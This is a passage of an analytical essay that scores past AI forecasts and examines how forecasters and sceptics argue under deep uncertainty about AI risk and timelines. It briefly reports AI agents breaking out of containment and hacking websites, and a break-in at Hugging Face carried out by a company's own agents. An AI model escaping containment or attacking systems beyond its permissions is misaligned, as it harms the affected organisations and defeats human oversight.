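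The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", because a proof from September 2026 cannot qualify before late 2028. Mayland will then score well because he read the rules carefully. But anyone who took the 2% as a judgement about what AI could do by 2027 would have been badly misled.

For the later dates, Mayland relied most on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A rival solved one about 20 months later. Hassabis had an obvious interest in optimism, but in this case his estimate was more accurate than the survey median, the panel or Todd's list.

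In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (May 2026), one mathematician made another good forecast by asking what would have to be true for progress to stop. The mathematician considered the idea that AI can find only proofs that need just a few hints, meaning the key ideas that would lead a person to the solution. That limit would last, the mathematician thought, only if AI were for some fundamental reason much less efficient than people at searching among possible hints. The mathematician saw no strong case for this, and so bet that there would be no plateau and that AI would soon solve problems nobody could dismiss as easier than expected, which it did four months later with Navier–Stokes.

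Mathematicians still have little data from which to extrapolate AI's progress in their field. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes First Proof, a benchmark in which researchers submit unpublished results from their current work and each AI system gets one attempt. The paper's author, a mathematician, considers the benchmark probably the most complete picture of AI's ability at research mathematics, but it hasn't been running long enough to show a trend.

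### The sceptics' lists

Sceptics also make lists, usually of what they expect AI to keep lacking. In March 2025, *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. The post makes enough definite claims to be scored.

The claim that has held up best is that trained reasoning wouldn't spread meaningfully beyond areas where answers are easy to check. The biggest advances since then have been in mathematics and programming, and METR found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. But the claim was probably too strong, because OpenAI's agents have been finishing a growing share of its researchers' longer tasks, and much of that work is harder to check than a benchmark. Better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the rise.

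Ruthenis also wrote that agents were still as bad at staying on course over long tasks as in the days of GPT-3.5, and that further scaling wouldn't help much. The best 50% horizon that month was about an hour. It has since grown about fortyfold, at least on well-defined tasks.

Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would probably not lead to "math being solved", and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading. Nobody has solved mathematics, but a report of a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture isn't misleading. Ruthenis could still reply that people did part of the work. In one of the earlier cases the post dismisses, scientists had picked a problem they knew to be within reach, and Ruthenis considered that choice most of the achievement. Navier–Stokes partly fits that description, because a rumour prompted OpenAI's attempt and its agents used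 an existing approach, but mathematicians had known about the problem for decades without solving it.

Although Ruthenis was the sceptic, he was more optimistic than Todd about FrontierMath. Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat it by the end of 2025, but thought a high score would mean little. Todd expected a high score to take longer and underestimated what would come with it.

To its credit, the post names a result that would undo its argument, which few forecasters do. Ruthenis wrote that if AI did solve mathematics, the consequences would be impossible to estimate and the other predictions might no longer hold. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, and when AI solved Millennium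 problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people replace each sign with a new one as soon as it appears. After the first six months of evidence, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but gave about a 20% chance that they would lead to something transformative.

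#### The missing ingredients

Another common sceptical argument is that AI can't match people until researchers solve certain problems, usually including continual learning, hierarchical planning, data efficiency and reliability.

Continual learning means that a system keeps learning while people use it, rather than having its weights fixed when training ends. Agents still lack this ability. They keep notes instead, which proved an unreliable substitute in the memory experiments.

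Hierarchical planning means breaking a job into tasks and those tasks into smaller ones, as when "make a sandwich" includes "get some bread". This entry is mostly out of date as a description of what agents can't do, because an agent could hardly finish a week's programming without planning this way. Developers didn't need the separate breakthrough that sceptics had said was necessary. Agents still sometimes plan badly, especially on work without a clear specification.

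Data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is still a limitation in training. Models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They need much less when they can consult the right material. For example, one model translated from Kalamang by looking things up in a single grammar book.

Reliability also remains an obstacle, though models have improved. An agent that completes half of week-long tasks may be 99% reliable only on tasks that take well under an hour, and many businesses need higher reliability than that.

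AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis even though two or three of the four gaps remain. The sceptics were largely right about what was missing, but they wrongly assumed that each ingredient was necessary for the abilities people care about. AI may still need the missing ingredients to do every job a person can do, but lacking them hasn't stopped it from doing some of the hardest intellectual work there is.

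*My AI Predictions for 2027* takes a more mixed view of what will happen by the end of 2027. It predicts that agents will stay on task much longer, especially on simple and well-specified work, and agents already do this. It also predicts broad agreement that language models have reached a plateau, which now looks unlikely. Finally, it predicts that AI will still be unable to write clever prose or come up with great business ideas. There is no agreed test for either ability, so people may still disagree about these predictions after the deadline.

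### Mostly an error of size

The most common error among the forecasts with numbers was misjudging the size of an effect. The forecasters had usually already named the cause, and had often observed it for months.

The clearest candidate for a missing cause is AI's contribution to AI research, which Todd's list didn't include as a separate driver. Todd admits giving too little weight to further acceleration. But this can't explain all of the forecast's error. LiveCodeBench Pro had already passed Todd's forecast by the end of 2025, and METR thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI's own help at that time.

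Todd's list may also look better than it was because its entries are broad. "Agent scaffolding" covers both a program that retries a failed command and a system in which 10,000 agents exchange ideas, so almost any new way of running models would count as a correct prediction. Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling" has the same weakness. A stricter list would have given each driver its own expected contribution. Some errors that now seem to come from misjudging the size of a listed driver's effect might then have turned out to come from a driver missing from the list.

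Errors in the link between benchmarks and abilities were fewer but more serious. Todd's 7% for a Millennium problem was partly an error of this kind, and so was the sceptics' belief that high scores on FrontierMath would mean little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have had trouble with the same link. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had used METR's horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's programmers, but that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

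Cotra suspects that the link may weaken further as horizons grow. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but teams routinely split a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, and a modest rise in its horizon would greatly expand what it could do. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since planning the split can take months and people benefit from understanding the whole project.

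This evidence comes from a few dozen forecasts, mostly by people who chose to publish their own scores. The forecasts aren't independent. Todd, Cotra, the Redwood writer and the LEAP panel all had to judge the same change of trend, so their errors are closer to one miss than to four. If progress had returned to its earlier pace in 2025, most of them would have erred in the other direction with the same lists of causes.

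AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that tracks the loudest public predictions, gives a different picture. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, it counted only one as correct, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. A sceptical reply on a forum copy of Todd's original article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, adds that Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving cars within about a year almost every year since 2015.

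The two records mostly cover different things. Forecasts of test scores tended to be too low, while predicted dates for changes in the workplace tended to be too early. Revenue is an exception. It depends on customers finding the models useful, but even the enthusiasts in the 2025 survey expected only about half of what the companies earned.

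## How forecasters and sceptics argue from deep uncertainty

Both sides of the AI debate take forecasters' mistakes as a sign that nobody can foresee what AI will do. Some conclude that governments should prepare for the worst, while others conclude that no particular fear deserves much attention.

Ignorance alone can't support either conclusion. Suppose that a person's model of the future gives a catastrophe a probability of m, and that the person sees a chance u that the model is wrong in some way nobody can specify. The overall probability is

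P = (1 − u) × m + u × b,

where b is the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong. If m is 90% and u is 40%, P is about 54% when b is 1%, 74% when b is 50%, and 90% when b is 90%. Admitting more ignorance means raising u, which moves P closer to b but doesn't help anyone choose b. Anyone who argues from ignorance therefore needs a further premise. It is usually about how much is at stake, how often similar things have happened, or who has to prove their case.

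### Three numbers from one belief

People also disagree about whether a stated probability should include u. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (Ngo, 2023) describes two conventions. Under *inside-view norms*, people report m, the probability their own model implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they first adjust it for gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens cooperating might still put the chance at 10% or 30% because the subject is so unfamiliar.

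Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks people following Knightian norms should ideally report a belief as three figures, for "true", "false" and "uncertain". In the example above, these would be 54%, 6% and 40%. People often add the uncertain part to "false", which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the statement is true. They could equally put the burden on whoever claims AI is safe, so one belief can produce three very different numbers.

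| What the speaker does with the uncertain 40% | Reported chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Leaves it out and reports the model's result | 90% |
| Counts it as "no catastrophe" | 54% |
| Counts it as "catastrophe" | 94% |

Ngo illustrates the trouble with an imaginary conversation. One person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and the other asks how anyone could be so sure about something unprecedented. The first answers that they see hardly any plausible paths to survival. The second replies that nobody can forecast such paths that well, and both get frustrated. The second assumes that the 90% already allows for unknown flaws, and thinks those flaws alone deserve more than 10%. The number therefore seems absurd to the second person whatever the reasons behind it, and the two never discuss the reasons.

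Ngo recalls that this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. He recommends describing the model instead, for example, "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive". A listener can then ask about the paths without first settling how far to trust forecasts. However, a reader of the post objected that some of these disagreements are more than misunderstandings, since people differ over whether to reason about AI as they do about other technologies.

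Ngo would estimate u from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long someone has studied the question and how many of their predictions came true. The mixed record of AI forecasts is so far a reason for a fairly large u. Another reader pointed out that it is not a reason for a high or a low b, because doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if a person has other grounds for optimism.

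### Preparing for the worst

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, makes a modest case for caution. In outline, the philosopher's argument is:

1. Humanity will eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and there is at least a 1% chance that it will do so within a decade.
2. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive this.
3. People should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control of the future, and a 1% chance of facing such a technology is enough to count.
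4. Therefore, research and precautions are urgent.

The third premise is about stakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of superintelligence and a 10% chance that it would kill everyone. The overall risk is then 0.1%, or an average of eight million deaths in a population of eight billion. Chappell also needs the 1% in the first premise, so he isn't arguing from ignorance alone. After the progress of 2026, it would be hard to defend a figure below 1%. A critic could reply that the chance is far lower in a typical decade, but a decade in which AI improves at an extraordinary rate isn't typical.

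A more demanding argument uses no probabilities. The *maximin* rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty*, a paper listed by Harvard Law School, describes the rule as tempting when people can list the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and suggests that AI may be such a case. Suppose that unrestricted development could score +100 or −1,000, and restricted development +20 or −50. Maximin favours restriction, however unlikely the −1,000 outcome is.

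Restriction could also leave powerful AI with a few companies, one of which loses control of it before anyone else has built defences. If that outcome is also worth −1,000, the rule no longer favours either option. Under radical uncertainty, where nobody can list all the outcomes, nobody knows either option's worst case. The argument for restriction therefore depends on the premise that restriction can't go nearly as wrong.

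Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet, reject that premise. They were replying to Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They say Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have looked normal so far, but thinks that its abilities emerge in ways even developers can't foresee and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

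In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction based on harm that hasn't happened needs a stronger justification than one based on harm that has. They also doubt that such a restriction would work for long, because models anyone can download are only months behind the best and one breakthrough in cheap training could undo it. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which governments could build by screening orders for synthetic DNA or by helping hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their software.

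Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that searches for security flaws. For years, such tools have worked on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too and ended up better protected, although Kapoor and Narayanan concede that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

Resilience suits unknown unknowns particularly well because some measures, such as good backups at a hospital, help with recovery from many kinds of failure without anyone having to name the threat. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about fairness is weaker. They object that restrictions burden AI companies for harm others do by misusing the technology, but in the break-in at Hugging Face two months later, a company's own agents did the damage.

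### Cowen's radical agnosticism

The economist Tyler Cowen also starts from deep uncertainty but favours the opposite policy. In his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that nobody at the start of the age of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what would follow. He sees AI as a change on that scale, so he thinks any specific story about its distant effects, including human extinction, is unlikely to come true. He calls this attitude "radical agnosticism".

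Cowen also suggests that clever people become alarmed because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to imagine how a transformed society would fit together. The longer people argue about the future, on this view, the more pessimistic they become. The experiments on fault trees and diagnoses support part of this, since people tend to overrate a possibility that someone has spelled out. But the same bias would also lead people to overrate a detailed story about AI curing diseases.

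Agnosticism alone doesn't show that anyone should build AI, so Cowen relies on other claims. Most Americans have lived through an unusual period without radical technological change, and he thinks it is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to protect. Printing contributed to religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Mao, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would choose it again. He also expects AI to help with other threats to humanity's survival and to keep the United States ahead of China. He does support research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some.

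Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and argues that nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander tries three ways to repair the argument. One is to use a base rate. None of a hundred or so major inventions has wiped out humanity, which gives a risk of about 0%. But a more intelligent human species has appeared a dozen or so times, and by Alexander's count each replaced its predecessor, which gives a risk of about 100%. Using a base rate therefore requires an argument for choosing one comparison over the other.

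Another is to count scenarios and weight them equally, which gives extinction a 1% chance if it is one of a hundred possible futures. But the aliens might want to study us, or their religion might require them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years, and these possibilities clearly don't deserve equal weight. Anyone could also make the danger look as small as they liked by inventing more harmless stories. The last is to assume that anything unproven has no chance of being true. Alexander compares this to doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as a reason to relax.

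Alexander's rule for complete ignorance, a probability of 50%, has the same problem as counting scenarios. If someone who knows nothing about AI gives a 50% chance each to it killing everyone, making everyone rich, and doing neither, the total is 150%. Elsewhere Alexander accepts that nobody is that ignorant about AI. In this reply he estimated the chance of extinction at 33%, which, like everyone else's estimate, was based on what he thought he knew.

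The reply barely answers Cowen's claim that the calm is ending anyway, which doesn't depend on the fallacy. A reader's comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* gives a better answer, which is that an engineer can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down even though nobody can foresee what nuclear power will do to civilisation. Cowen accepts that people can make imperfect short-term predictions, so the dispute is partly over whether predicting an AI catastrophe is more like predicting the long-run effects of printing or predicting the failure of a faulty reactor.

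### Numbers that policy should not use

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust predictions as much as Cowen does, but their target is narrower. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they argued that a government must justify limiting people's freedom. If it relies on a probability, someone has to be able to defend the number to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that.

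A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a reliable model. Scientists do this for asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but no such model exists for technology and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A government that would adopt a burdensome measure only for a risk above 1% would adopt it on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

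Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that a good track record can show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of being ahead. They conclude that nobody could detect such a bias from the data.

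That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation has the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only for events with a chance below 1%, so most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event that rare, roughly 1,100 would be enough. The practical point still holds, because nobody has 1,100 past events that resemble extinction by AI.

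Alexander defends such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much someone knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. People who avoid numbers have to use words like "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 25%.

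Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object only to governments relying on these particular probabilities, so this argument answers an objection they mostly don't make. The two-coin example also supports their case. A few tosses would soon change the estimate for the biased coin but hardly affect the one for the fair coin, so a policymaker deciding whether to act or to investigate needs to know more than the 50% estimate.

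Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, discusses policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* and recalls the conflicting signals before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Articles in *Foreign Policy* and Al Jazeera argued that Russia wouldn't invade, or probably wouldn't, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Metaculus users put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. These figures let readers track the growing danger. But one correct forecast proves little, and forecasters had many past wars to learn from.

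Hickman's other objection is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is itself a forecast, and Hickman asks how large the increase would be. In a comment on their essay, Englander objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do good even if the risk is negligible, so he asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

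Their extra premise appears in a footnote to their essay, where they call the burden of evidence "asymmetric" because people are using high estimates of risk to call for limits on freedom. That is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to justify a law. But the risk is the same whoever has to prove it, so a government that waits for proof is still exposed to it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, partly answers Englander's objection. It recommends *robust* policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, for example, would be useful in almost any future. But the paper also advises governments to promote freely available models, cautiously, while admitting that this might make a superintelligence harder to control, so that policy isn't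 robust by the paper's own standard.

### A wide spread of dates

Toby Ord agrees that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, but he thinks probabilities are the right way to express that uncertainty. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he notes that well-informed experts have disagreed about the date for years, and that most of them are very unsure themselves. He concludes that nobody should be confident in a narrow range, and that plans should allow for both early and late dates.

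Ord's own median is 2038 for the point at which AI would be able to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and would have doubled the pace of science and technology. He gives an 80% chance that this point is between 3 and 100 years away. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasting early dates, gave a wide range for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. He considered 2028 the most likely year, but gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

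Ord warns officials against treating this uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't assume it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since it will probably come too late for them to prepare.

Ord therefore recommends a mix of plans. Governments should guard against an early date, when the world would be least prepared, but some people should still start projects that take years. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. At the same odds, a long project that would do three times as much good as a quick one, but only if it finishes in time, is worth 2.4 times as much. It remains the better choice unless the chance of an early arrival exceeds two-thirds.

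So the decision depends on how likely an early date is, and spreading probability widely over many dates doesn't determine that. Two people might both expect transformative AI within the next hundred years and claim to know nothing more. One considers every year equally likely, which gives a 5% chance for the next five years. The other considers a wait of one to two years as likely as a wait of two to four, and so on for each doubling up to a hundred years, which gives 35%. Both have spread their probability widely, and neither has a better claim to ignorance.

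Ord gets his figures by adding the premise that disagreeing experts deserve similar weight. That is sensible when nobody can tell who is right, but averaging their views doesn't remove the errors they share. Many of them had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so even a wide range built from their views could put too little probability on the next few years.

### Who has to name the mechanism

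A sceptic can accept all this and still insist that anyone who predicts a sudden leap must explain how it would happen. Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, debated this demand with Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025).

Cotra and Narayanan readily agreed on which dimensions matter. One was how well AI can transfer skills from areas with plenty of training data, such as games and code, to areas with little. Narayanan added how much harm errors do. He thought agents that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. Narayanan also wanted better measurements of reliability, and Cotra wanted better measurements of how well AI learns something new from few examples. They also agreed on a test. Cotra described an agent that could reliably do something like planning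 a wedding, but too slowly and expensively to sell, and Narayanan replied that it would be "super convincing" evidence against his view.

Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about what might happen without showing up on any of these measures first. Cotra worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up their own research, so the public would see only modest products until a far more general system arrived. Narayanan expected AI's effects on the world to stay gradual whatever happened inside the companies. He thought that if there was no warning, the most likely reason would be that people had measured the wrong things. He saw no point in reasoning about a world of companies run entirely by AI, because he thought it was as hard to predict as electricity or computers would have been in the 1760s.

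They were also thinking of different events. Narayanan was concerned with when most of the economy will have changed, which depends on cautious adopters such as hospitals and law firms. Cotra was thinking of the first disaster AI causes, which could come sooner because criminals can use AI without waiting for regulators.

Narayanan argues that without gradual change, the case for intervention has the same form as a warning that aliens might land tomorrow. Nobody can disprove such a warning, and it could justify any expense. He therefore wants those who call for intervention to propose something observable that would rise as the danger grows. Here too, the argument relies on an extra premise, that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts the leap.

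Cotra tried to meet the demand by imagining that she could see how AI companies use their own systems, and found that staff increasingly let AI lead teams and control large sums of money. Narayanan said such a finding would substantially change his views, and he supported making companies more transparent. METR had fairly close to this kind of access during its eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. But METR's published estimate was of the speed of research, not how many decisions staff leave to AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

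Other forecasters do name a mechanism. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, producing models capable enough to overturn the sceptics' calculations. Researchers can measure whether AI is speeding up AI research, so Narayanan can dispute this prediction but can't compare it to a warning about aliens.

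Naming what could break a forecast is harder when the forecaster's concepts may be wrong. A reader of Ngo's post suggested that forecasters could name the assumptions their models depend on, such as cheap inference. Ngo replied that the deeper doubt is whether a concept like self-improvement will be relevant at all. He imagined someone in about 1820 trying to guess which science would be moving fastest two centuries later. That person could have considered every science they knew or could imagine and still not have thought of computer science.

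### The steady arrival of new skills

Michael Dickens gives a reason to expect new abilities without naming a mechanism that would produce them. In *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026), he observes that in 2021 AI couldn't reliably do arithmetic and could write only short pieces of code. By 2025 it could write code on its own, and by August 2026 it was settling century-old conjectures every week. He argues that the simplest extrapolation is that AI will keep acquiring skills it now lacks, so it is a bold prediction that AI will get better at mathematics and programming but learn nothing else.

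Dickens argues from a base rate, with the added assumption that AI will keep gaining new skills at roughly the rate it has so far. He doesn't claim to know which skills will come next. Suppose someone had listed 20 things AI couldn't do in 2021, and it had learned 12 of them by 2026. At the same rate, it would learn about five of the remaining eight in the next five years. But the easiest skills may have come first. Many of the recent gains are in areas where a computer can check the answer, and models have made less progress on work that calls for judgement. The rate could also rise, because AI is now speeding up AI research.

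This premise can be tested, unlike the prospect of an alien landing. Researchers can keep a fixed list of tasks that current models fail and count how many each new model completes. That count would partly provide the observable measure Narayanan asked for, but it would miss any skill nobody had thought to list.

The trend isn't enough to support alarm either. Dickens predicts that, unless progress stalls or people stop it, AI will do everything better than humans, who will then no longer control the future. But AI could do a job better than people without having authority over it, so his conclusion needs the further premise that people will give up control or lose it.

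Dickens's argument is most convincing as advice about planning. He is wary of any project lasting several years in which AI does what it is good at today and people do the rest, because that division of labour will probably be out of date before the project ends. In 2023, for example, some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", experts at phrasing requests to get the best results from language models. Within a couple of years, models responded well enough to ordinary requests that the skill was hardly worth having.
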